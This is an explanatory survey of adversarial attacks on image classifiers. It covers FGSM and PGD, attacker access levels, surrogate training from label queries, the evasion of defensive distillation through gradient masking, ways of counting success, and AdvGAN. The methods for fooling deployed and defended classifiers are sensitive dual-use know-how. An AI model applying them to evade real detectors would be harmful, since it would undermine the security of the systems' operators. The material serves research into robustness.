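# Semi-white-box and black-box adversarial attacks on defended neural networks

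## What the attacker knows and how success is counted

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually very small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard example is an attack on an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Text, audio and malware classifiers are also vulnerable, but most measurements concern images.

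*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates research on adversarial attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could fool a linear filter. Interest grew quickly from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks for object recognition. Researchers then proposed defences, and others broke many of them.

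Attackers rarely have a deployed model's parameters, so much of the research concerns attackers who had access to the model once, hold a similar model, or can only send inputs and read the answers. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) collected 164 attacks on image classifiers from work in which the attacker cannot see inside the target. Most of those evaluations report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. To interpret this rate, a reader needs to know what the attacker knew and which inputs were counted.

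### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

Write f for the classifier, x for an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and y for its true class. An adversarial example is an input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for a measure of distance, most often the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, each value may move by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, about 3% of the range. Some studies instead use the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2) or the number of altered pixels (ℓ0). An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class t, so its condition is f(x′) = t.

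The budget has to suit the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allowed ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It chose this value because an MNIST pixel in effect records only ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits. For photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 16/255, about 0.06.

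Papers differ on what counts as an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) compares the model's answer on x′ with its answer on x, as above. Suya and colleagues compare the answer on x′ with the true class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the report on a contest organised by Google Brain, applies the term to any input altered to cause an error, even if the model still answers correctly. The difference matters mainly for images that the model already misclassifies, because its answer differs from the true class before any attack.

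The basic method for finding adversarial examples comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a network with parameters θ gives the true class y a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. The attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting x. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

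x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In a three-pixel example, the classifier is logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, +1 and −1. Its weights are w = (2, −3, 1), and it predicts +1 when the score w·x is positive. The image x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) belongs to class +1. Its score is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5, which the logistic function converts to a 62% probability for the correct class. The loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss with respect to x has signs (−, +, −). The attacker shifts each pixel by ε = 0.1 in these directions and obtains x′ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.3). The new score is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the probability of the correct class drops to 48% and the model predicts −1.

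The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this fact. If an input has n values and the average absolute weight is m, the score can move by εmn. This possible change grows with n, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, with an average absolute weight of 0.01, the score can move by 0.96. For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging input within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

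Deep networks are only roughly linear, and there one long step may miss. FGSM's purpose is speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and it does not look for the smallest change that works. The usual stronger attack takes many short steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. With α = 0.04 in the three-pixel case, the first pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.46 to 0.42. The third step would take it to 0.38, but the projection moves it back to 0.40. The result is the same as with FGSM, because the gradient of a linear model never changes sign. In a deep network the signs change along the way, and short steps let the attack adjust its direction.

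Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the attack from a random point inside the budget, and their version is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Kurakin and colleagues find the name confusing because the older basic iterative method (also called I-FGSM) projects in the same way and differs only in starting from x itself. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and this conjecture is a large part of why PGD became a standard test.

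### Levels of access

Both formulas contain ∇ₓL, which an attacker can compute exactly only with the parameters of the target model, the one the attacker wants to fool. A white-box attacker has these parameters and the model's architecture for every input. Few real attackers have this much access, but Biggio and Roli explain that testing the white-box case gives a worst case against which to judge a system.

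A semi-white-box attacker has the same full access, but only during training. The term comes from the AdvGAN paper, *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018). The attacker uses the target's gradients to train a generator, a second network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Once trained, the generator produces a perturbation for each new image in one pass, without access to the target or any further search.

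"Grey-box" is a much looser term than "semi-white-box". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies it to everything between white-box and black-box, including an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters and one who knows the parameters but not the training data. Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker knows what kind of learning algorithm the target uses and can collect similar data. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) gives knowledge of the training data as its example, while *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) associates the term with restricted query access. Many of these attackers never see the target's gradients, whereas a semi-white-box attacker has full access to them while training the generator. Treating the two terms as synonyms therefore badly understates the access AdvGAN needs.

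Black-box attackers never have the target's parameters or gradients. Those with the most access can query the model and read a score for every class, which lets them estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change. Changing each input value separately, once up and once down, takes 6,144 queries to estimate one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, so later methods change many values at once in random directions. Other methods don't estimate the gradient; they try random changes and keep those that help. Commercial services often return scores only for the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues found that almost nobody had studied this intermediate case.

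With label queries, the attacker sees only the class the model predicts. A small change to the image usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from it unless the image is close to the boundary between two classes. Attackers therefore commonly start from an image that already gets the wrong label they want, and move it towards the original image while keeping that label.

The most restricted attacker sends no queries. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), this attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models (called "substitutes" in older papers), crafts adversarial examples on them with a method such as PGD, and sends the results to the target. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of an example that fools one network to fool others too. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer at between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the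 models and the data. Suya and colleagues describe a malware writer who cannot test against the victim's detector beforehand. Hybrid attacks combine transfer with queries, for instance by starting a query attack from an example crafted on a surrogate.

Less access usually means a weaker attack. Mądry and colleagues trained two networks to resist attack and measured their robust accuracy, the share of inputs each network still classified correctly under attack. On MNIST, it was more than 89% against the strongest white-box attacks and more than 95% against transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 46% and 64%.

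The ordering describes what attackers could do in principle, but published methods do not always follow it. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to models that reveal only the winning class's score. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong class with up to 100,000 queries per image, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses only labels.

### Knowledge of the data and of the defence

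An attacker who cannot see the model may still know what data it was trained on. Biggio and Roli distinguish knowledge of the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, and they doubt that any attacker knows nothing at all. For example, anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

How closely the attacker's data match the target's matters, especially for transfer attacks. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes a black-box attacker who cannot query the target and does not know its training set, but trains a surrogate on other data, ideally from the same distribution. Suya and colleagues classify attackers by whether their data overlap with the target's completely, partly or not at all, and by whether they have enough data to train a useful model. A downloaded surrogate's training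 data count too, because the attacker benefits from them without holding them. Suya and colleagues found that researchers had studied complete overlap the most. They found no attack designed for plentiful data with partial or no overlap, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic case. Many published transfer rates therefore come from surrogates trained on the same images as the target, which favors the attacker.

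Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner, who tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. An adaptive attack is one designed around the defence in place.

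What the attacker knows can decide the result. One of the ten methods, from Grosse and colleagues, retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the attacks by an attacker with zero knowledge. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, with an average change to the image only about 10% larger.

NIST includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box. This is convenient but leaves out a common case, since an attacker who can only query the target for labels may still know that it cleans its inputs first. In the reverse case, Xiao and colleagues gave their semi-white-box attacker the parameters of an undefended model, then tested the images on defended versions that the attacker knew nothing about.

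### Families of defence

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training image, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss, and ordinary training then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM for this search, and the error of an MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin and colleagues warn that a network trained this way tends to resist the kind of perturbation it was trained on but may not resist others.

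Input transformation and denoising alter the image before it reaches the classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. The defender may compress the image as a JPEG, smooth it with a median filter, store it at lower precision or pass it through a network trained to remove perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues report that these defences fail against white-box attackers who know about them, but that a denoising defence won the black-box contest they describe.

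Purification rebuilds the image with a generative model before classifying it. In the diffusion version, the defender adds random noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, and classifies the result. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the content of the image.

In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a large enough margin, the defender has a mathematical guarantee, which holds with high probability, that no change to the input below a certain Euclidean length could have altered the result. The guarantee covers only small changes, and the noise somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

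Query monitoring detects attacks from a user's pattern of queries rather than from individual images. A query attack sends many nearly identical images, so the operator records recent inputs and blocks or misleads any account whose queries are too similar. This does not stop an attacker who crafts the adversarial image on a surrogate model and sends only that image.

Some of these defences look stronger in tests than they are because of gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but hardly moves the boundaries between classes. PGD then fails even though adversarial examples still exist, and examples crafted on a surrogate model often fool the defended one. Kurakin and colleagues note that adversarial training can unintentionally cause gradient masking. If a transfer attack beats a white-box attack on the same defended model, gradient masking is the likely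 cause.

### Three ways of counting success

Suppose a model misclassifies 280 of 1,000 images before any attack (a clean error of 28%) and 300 after an untargeted attack.

The simplest measure of success is the error rate on all attacked inputs, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate this way, and it equals 100% minus the robust accuracy. It includes errors the network makes without any attack, so submitting the original images unchanged already gives a success rate of 28%.

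Subtracting the clean error from the error under attack gives the rise in error, here 2 percentage points. This excludes the 28% error the model makes without an attack, but it also means no attack on this model can score above 72 points.

Success can also mean the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. If the attack corrected none of the model's earlier mistakes, it changed the result for 20 of the 720 images the model had classified correctly, a success rate of about 2.8%. According to Suya and colleagues, the black-box evaluations they surveyed count only correctly labelled images in this way, mostly without explicit mention.

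The condition about corrected mistakes is needed because a perturbation can also push a misclassified image into the right class by accident. If that happened to 10 images, the attack must have caused 30 new errors to reach the same total of 300, and the rate becomes 30 of 720, or 4.2%. The other two counts do not change. Readers can therefore only estimate this rate from a published table of error rates, unless the paper also reports what happened to each image.

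The choice of count matters less for strong attacks. An attack that leaves the same model with 950 errors scores 95%, 67 points and, again assuming it corrects no mistakes, 93%. The counts differ more for weak attacks on defended models, which often have a high clean error. This is one reason why published rates disagree.

Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem because success means that the model assigns the image to the class the attacker chose, which seldom happens by mistake with an unaltered image. For query attacks, the success rate should be reported with the limit on queries per image, because an attack that fails within 1,000 queries may succeed within 10,000.

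## Training a surrogate from the target's answers

A transfer attack needs a surrogate, and before 2016 researchers usually trained theirs on a large labelled dataset. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016; conference version 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues removed the need for such a dataset by using the target to label the data. Their attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data and sees only the predicted class for each image. The paper describes attacks on classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers later used the method as the black-box test of their own defences.

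### Growing a dataset from a few images

The attacker cannot ask for the label of every possible image, and random images do not help. Papernot and colleagues tried choosing inputs with Gaussian noise, and the resulting surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target was built for. Their method starts from a few realistic images instead:

1. The attacker collects a small seed set, for instance ten images of each digit, and picks a type of network that suits the task.
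2. The attacker sends the images to the target and records the class it returns for each.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on these labelled images.
4. For every image in the set, the attacker adds a new one a short step away, in a direction computed from the surrogate.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then crafts adversarial examples on the surrogate and sends them to the target.

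Step 4 is Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If Sₖ is the set after k rounds, the next set is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { x + λ · sign(J(x)[O(x)]) : x in Sₖ }

O(x) is the class the target assigned to x. J(x) is the surrogate's Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that class's output changes as that pixel gets brighter. The formula moves every pixel by λ, usually 0.1, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the row for class O(x).

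Suppose the surrogate is the three-pixel model with weights (2, −3, 1), and the target classifies the image (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) as +1. The surrogate's output for +1 rises with pixels one and three and falls with pixel two, so the attacker raises pixels one and three by 0.1 and lowers pixel two by 0.1, which gives the new image (0.6, 0.2, 0.5). The surrogate gives this image a 75% probability of belonging to +1. If the target returns −1, the attacker has found a mistake in the surrogate, and the next round of training can correct it. The method aims to query the target where the surrogate's output changes fastest.

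Repeated steps in the same direction eventually push pixels out of their valid range. Papernot and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of λ every few rounds. After nine rounds, this raised the surrogate's agreement with a neural-network target from 78% to 89% of test images.

Each round doubles the set, and each image needs one label, so starting with n seed images requires n · 2ᵏ queries after k rounds. A hundred seeds require 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To stop the doubling, the attacker can run σ ordinary rounds and then generate new images from only κ randomly chosen ones per round. The follow-up paper *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also uses this technique. The total is then n · 2^σ + κ(k − σ) queries. With a hundred seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

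These numbers are low because the surrogate only needs boundaries between classes that are similar to the target's. Tramèr and colleagues, who wanted exact parameters, needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network.

### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

The three companies let customers upload data and trained a classifier on it automatically. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST digits to each service and attacked the resulting models. They could not see how MetaMind or Google built the models, so the test was properly black-box, but none of the targets was a commercial product in use.

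MetaMind's classifier took 36 hours to train and reached 94.97% accuracy. The researchers built one surrogate from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the surrogates were only 81% and 67% accurate. The researchers then used each surrogate to alter all 10,000 MNIST test images with FGSM at ε = 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the images altered using the first surrogate and 78.72% of those altered using the trackpad surrogate. An attacker could therefore succeed without images from the target's dataset, at least for a task whose inputs anyone can draw.

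The researchers attacked Amazon and Google models that were about 92% accurate. They started from 100 MNIST test images and tried both neural networks and logistic regression as surrogates. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified at ε = 0.3. The attacks with 2,000 queries used random selection and alternating steps.

| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
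|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why a logistic surrogate did so well with only 800 queries.

These rates include a clean error of 5% to 8%, but the perturbation size affects them much more. A perturbation of 0.3 is almost a third of the pixel range, and the rates fall steeply below it. Against an MNIST network that the researchers trained locally, the attack succeeded on 22% of images at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5. Against another local network, which classified colour photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, it succeeded on 64% to 69% at ε = 0.3.

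Papernot and colleagues also concluded that the surrogate's architecture had a limited effect, but their figures suggest a larger one. At ε = 0.4, adversarial images made with a surrogate that shared the target's architecture fooled the target 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 54% for three surrogates without convolutional layers.

### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

At the time, defensive distillation was one of the most promising defences. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a method for compressing large networks. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns raw class scores zᵢ (the logits) into probabilities:

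pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, labels the training images with that network's probabilities, and trains a second network of the same design on those labels at the same temperature. The defender then sets T back to 1 when using the second network. In the 2015 tests, this defense cut the success rate of a targeted attack that alters a few pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped FGSM.

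Papernot and colleagues used a surrogate to evade defensive distillation. They distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they computed it on the distilled network, but it succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on an undistilled surrogate trained on that network's labels. They introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that can be evaded in this way.

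Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the gradient nearly vanishes. During training the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. At T = 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the defender resets T to 1, the softmax no longer scales these logits down, so it gives the winning class a probability of almost exactly 1, and changing a pixel hardly affects that probability.

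An example with two classes and a single input value x shows the effect. The image is at x = 0.4, and the boundary between the classes is at 0.6. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit of the correct class minus the other logit. In an undefended model with z = 10(0.6 − x), the loss at the image is 0.13 and rises with a slope of 1.2, so FGSM increases x.

Multiplying z by 100, roughly as distillation at T = 100 does, leaves the boundary at 0.6 but raises z at the image to 200. The loss and its slope there are both below 10⁻⁸⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss curve is flat from the image almost to the boundary and then rises steeply, reaching 10 at x = 0.61 and 100 at x = 0.7. Because the sign of a zero slope is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

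A surrogate trained on this model's labels learns a boundary near 0.6, where the labels change, say at 0.62. The attacker trains the surrogate at the normal temperature, so its score changes gradually, as z = 10(0.62 − x), and its loss at the image has a slope of about 1. With ε = 0.3, the attacker moves the image to 0.7, which is past both boundaries, and the distilled model misclassifies it. If the defence had moved the boundary to 0.8, the surrogate would still give the right direction, but the image would not reach the boundary.

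In a real image, the surrogate's gradient must have the right sign for many pixels at once. Papernot and colleagues compared the gradient signs of their surrogates and an undefended target on the MNIST test images. The signs matched more often than chance near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and agreement grew with each round of training. Agreement was also lower for surrogates whose examples transferred less well, a correlation that fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

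Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), following Athalye and colleagues, also lists randomness when the model runs and operations that have no usable derivative.

An attacker with white-box access could defeat distillation without a surrogate. Carlini and Wagner modified the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient and making two smaller changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average, compared with 86% of images on an ordinary network. Their later attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded every time on both kinds of network. In 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a revised one.

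### Adversarial training resisted at one perturbation size

Google's service did not allow proper adversarial training, so Papernot and colleagues approximated it by periodically adding large batches of adversarial examples. The resulting model misclassified every adversarial image from a surrogate trained for six rounds. They then trained MNIST networks locally, generating new FGSM examples after every batch, and attacked each network with FGSM computed on either the network itself or a surrogate.

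| ε in training | ε in attack | Success, computed on the target | Success, computed on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The network trained at 0.3 resisted attacks of the same size and lost some of its protection at 0.4. The network trained at 0.15 did much worse, and the surrogate attack beat the direct one, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues concluded that defenders should train against larger perturbations. However, both attacks on the weaker network used at least twice the perturbation it had trained on, and the table gives no result at 0.15. The 0.91% was also measured against single-step FGSM, the same method the defender trained with, so it does not show how the network would fare against PGD.

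Later defences without adversarial training mostly did poorly against this kind of attack. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine of them on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their strongest attacker had all the training images, relabelled them with the defended model and generated more images. On each dataset, seven of the nine defences raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points compared with an undefended model.

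The best defense was Buffer Zones, in which several networks each transform the image differently and the system rejects it unless they all agree on its class. One version gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 against one of the attacks but lost 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images. Mahmood and colleagues point out that rejection also leaves the surrogate with less training data, because a rejected image comes back without a class label.

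### How many queries and how much data

In 2016, a few thousand queries were enough for handwritten digits. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy models through queries, found that most studies used up to 50,000 queries, or between 0.01 and 1 query per image in the target's training set. Attacks without any real images usually needed millions. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reduced this to under 40,000 and noted that every earlier attack with fewer than 2,500 queries had relied on the target's original data. These studies mostly measure how well the copy reproduces the target rather than how well adversarial examples transfer.

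*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) measured both the surrogate's accuracy and the success of transfer attacks. Its attacker first trained the surrogate on pictures from publicly available image generators and then queried the target. Going from 10,000 to 200,000 queries raised the surrogate's accuracy only from 84.2% to 87.8%, but the success of untargeted transfer attacks rose from 68.8% to 99.3%. The study found that attacks transferred better from more accurate surrogates, whereas Papernot and colleagues had found no strong link on traffic signs, where attacks from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred as well as those from others with 71%. The two results are compatible, since the 2016 comparison involved different architectures and seed sets, while the 2025 study varied the number of queries.

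An attacker who only cares about a few images can use a surrogate that is accurate only near each of them. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) trains a new surrogate for every attacked image, using that image and the 299 most similar ones from a random pool of 10,000, all labelled by the target. If an adversarial example fools the surrogate but not the target, the attack adds it to the training data with the target's label, shrinks the search region around it and tries again. On 100 correctly classified ImageNet images, the attack always succeeded, with an average of 488 queries per image against a standard network. At that rate, 100 images require almost 49,000 queries, whereas the 2016 surrogates were trained with a few thousand queries and then used to attack 10,000 images. The largest change to a pixel value in each image was also 0.153 on average, more than twice the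 common ImageNet limit of 16/255.

All the targets in these tests were undefended. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that their method finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, but the proof assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the target has no adversarial example in the search region, training on the failed attempts eventually leaves the surrogate with none there either, and the assumption no longer holds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a target whose defence has removed the adversarial examples within the budget.

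## A generator trained once against the target: AdvGAN

AdvGAN, a semi-white-box attack that Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a single generator once, and the attacker then uses it for every image. Chistyakova and Pautov's attack instead trains a new surrogate for each image.

AdvGAN's main advantage is speed. Xiao and colleagues measured how long each method took to produce 1,000 adversarial images. An optimisation attack of the kind Carlini and Wagner developed took more than three hours, FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and the trained generator took less than 0.01 seconds. These times exclude training the generator, so the method saves time mainly for an attacker with many images. The generator also produces only one perturbation per image, and an attacker who no longer has the target's gradients cannot improve one that fails. PGD can take more steps or restart from another point.

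### Generator, discriminator and target

AdvGAN is based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In AdvGAN, the generator G takes a real image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), which the attacker adds to the image. The discriminator D receives original and perturbed images and estimates the probability that each is an original. AdvGAN also uses the target network f, which the attacker has already obtained and leaves unchanged.

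Three losses guide the training. The GAN loss measures how well the discriminator separates the two kinds of image:

L_GAN = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number and the generator to lower it. The generator can lower it only by making perturbed images look like originals. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors because earlier work had found that this made GAN training more stable.

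The adversarial loss measures how far the target is from giving the wrong class t that the attacker wants:

L_adv = average of ℓ(x + G(x), t)

Here ℓ can be any classification loss. Xiao and colleagues used one from Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of class t. The loss is zero once t has the highest score, so moving an image further past the decision boundary does not reduce it.

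The hinge loss penalises perturbations whose Euclidean length exceeds a bound c:

L_hinge = average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The combined objective is

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

where α and β set the weight of each part. The generator minimises L while the discriminator maximises it.

The hinge loss limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, but the tests limit the change to each pixel, to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 stays within the per-pixel limit but gives a Euclidean length of 8.4. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they enforced the per-pixel limit, although clipping the generator's output would be enough.

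### One training step

Training repeats the following steps on batches of 128 images:

1. The generator produces a perturbation for each image.
2. The discriminator classifies the original and perturbed images, and the attacker adjusts its weights to raise L_GAN.
3. The target classifies the perturbed images, and the attacker computes L.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to lower L.

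Suppose the image is a handwritten 7 and the attacker wants the target to classify it as a 1. The generator's first perturbation has length 3.4, and the bound c is 3, so the hinge loss is 3.4 − 3 = 0.4. The target gives the perturbed image a score of 4.0 for class 7 and 2.5 for class 1, so the adversarial loss is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The discriminator assigns a probability of 0.3 that the image is an original, so the generator's part of the GAN loss is log 0.7, or −0.36. With α and β both equal to 1, the total loss is 1.5 − 0.36 + 0.4 = 1.54.

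After an update, the same image might get scores of 3.4 for class 7 and 2.9 for class 1, a probability of 0.4 from the discriminator and a perturbation of length 3.5. The total is now 0.5 − 0.51 + 0.5 = 0.49. The perturbation is slightly longer, but this raised its loss by less than the other two losses fell. The target still classifies the image as a 7, and further updates have to close the gap of 0.5 between the two class scores.

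Step 4 is where the attacker needs white-box access. Let φ stand for the generator's weights and x′ for the perturbed image. By the chain rule, the adversarial loss changes with φ at the rate

∂L_adv/∂φ = (∂ℓ/∂x′) · (∂G/∂φ)

The first factor is the gradient of a loss with respect to the target's input, the same kind of gradient that FGSM and PGD use. The second comes from the attacker's own generator. FGSM uses the input gradient on one image and then discards it, while AdvGAN uses it to update the generator's weights, which affect every later image. After training, the attacker can discard the discriminator.

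### What the discriminator contributes

Baluja and Fischer had independently trained a network to produce adversarial images in 2017, without a discriminator. To test what their discriminator added, Xiao and colleagues trained generators on MNIST with three different objectives, limiting the change to each pixel to 0.3. The attack succeeded on 86.2% of images with an objective similar to Baluja and Fischer's, which adds the length of the perturbation to the adversarial loss. Replacing the plain length with the hinge loss raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

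The first improvement is easy to explain, because a plain length penalty shrinks every perturbation, even one well within the budget, whereas the hinge loss leaves short perturbations alone. The discriminator's effect is harder to explain, because adding a requirement for the generator to meet might be expected to lower the success rate. The discriminator may make training more stable or steer the generator towards perturbations that lose less of their effect when the per-pixel limit is applied. Xiao and colleagues report one success rate per objective, without repeated training runs, so some of the seven-point difference could also come from chance or tuning.

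Xiao and colleagues originally added the discriminator to make the adversarial images more realistic, and they tested this on larger photographs. They attacked Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier, using 100 images from the contest that Kurakin and colleagues describe. Each attack aimed at a random wrong class and could change a pixel value by at most 0.01. All 100 attacks succeeded. Fifty online workers then saw pairs of original and adversarial images for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the adversarial image in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give.

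This test is weak evidence about the discriminator, though, because the workers did not compare AdvGAN's images with those of another attack. A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, and people might find FGSM or PGD images with changes that small just as realistic. On MNIST, where the budget was 30 times larger, Xiao and colleagues noticed that the perturbations in the black-box version somewhat highlighted the original digit.

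### Static and dynamic distillation

An attacker without the target's gradients can train the generator against a surrogate. Xiao and colleagues obtain the surrogate by distillation, training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Defensive distillation uses the same technique for a different purpose. The attacker sends images x to the black-box target b and adjusts the surrogate f to minimise the average cross-entropy between f(x) and b(x), which measures how much the two outputs disagree.

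In static distillation, the attacker does this once and then trains the generator against the finished surrogate. The weakness is that the surrogate has only learned from ordinary images, so it may disagree with the target on the altered images the generator produces. Dynamic distillation corrects this by alternating between two updates:

1. The attacker keeps the surrogate fixed and trains the generator and discriminator against it.
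2. The attacker sends the generator's new images to the target, and trains the surrogate on the answers together with those for the original images.

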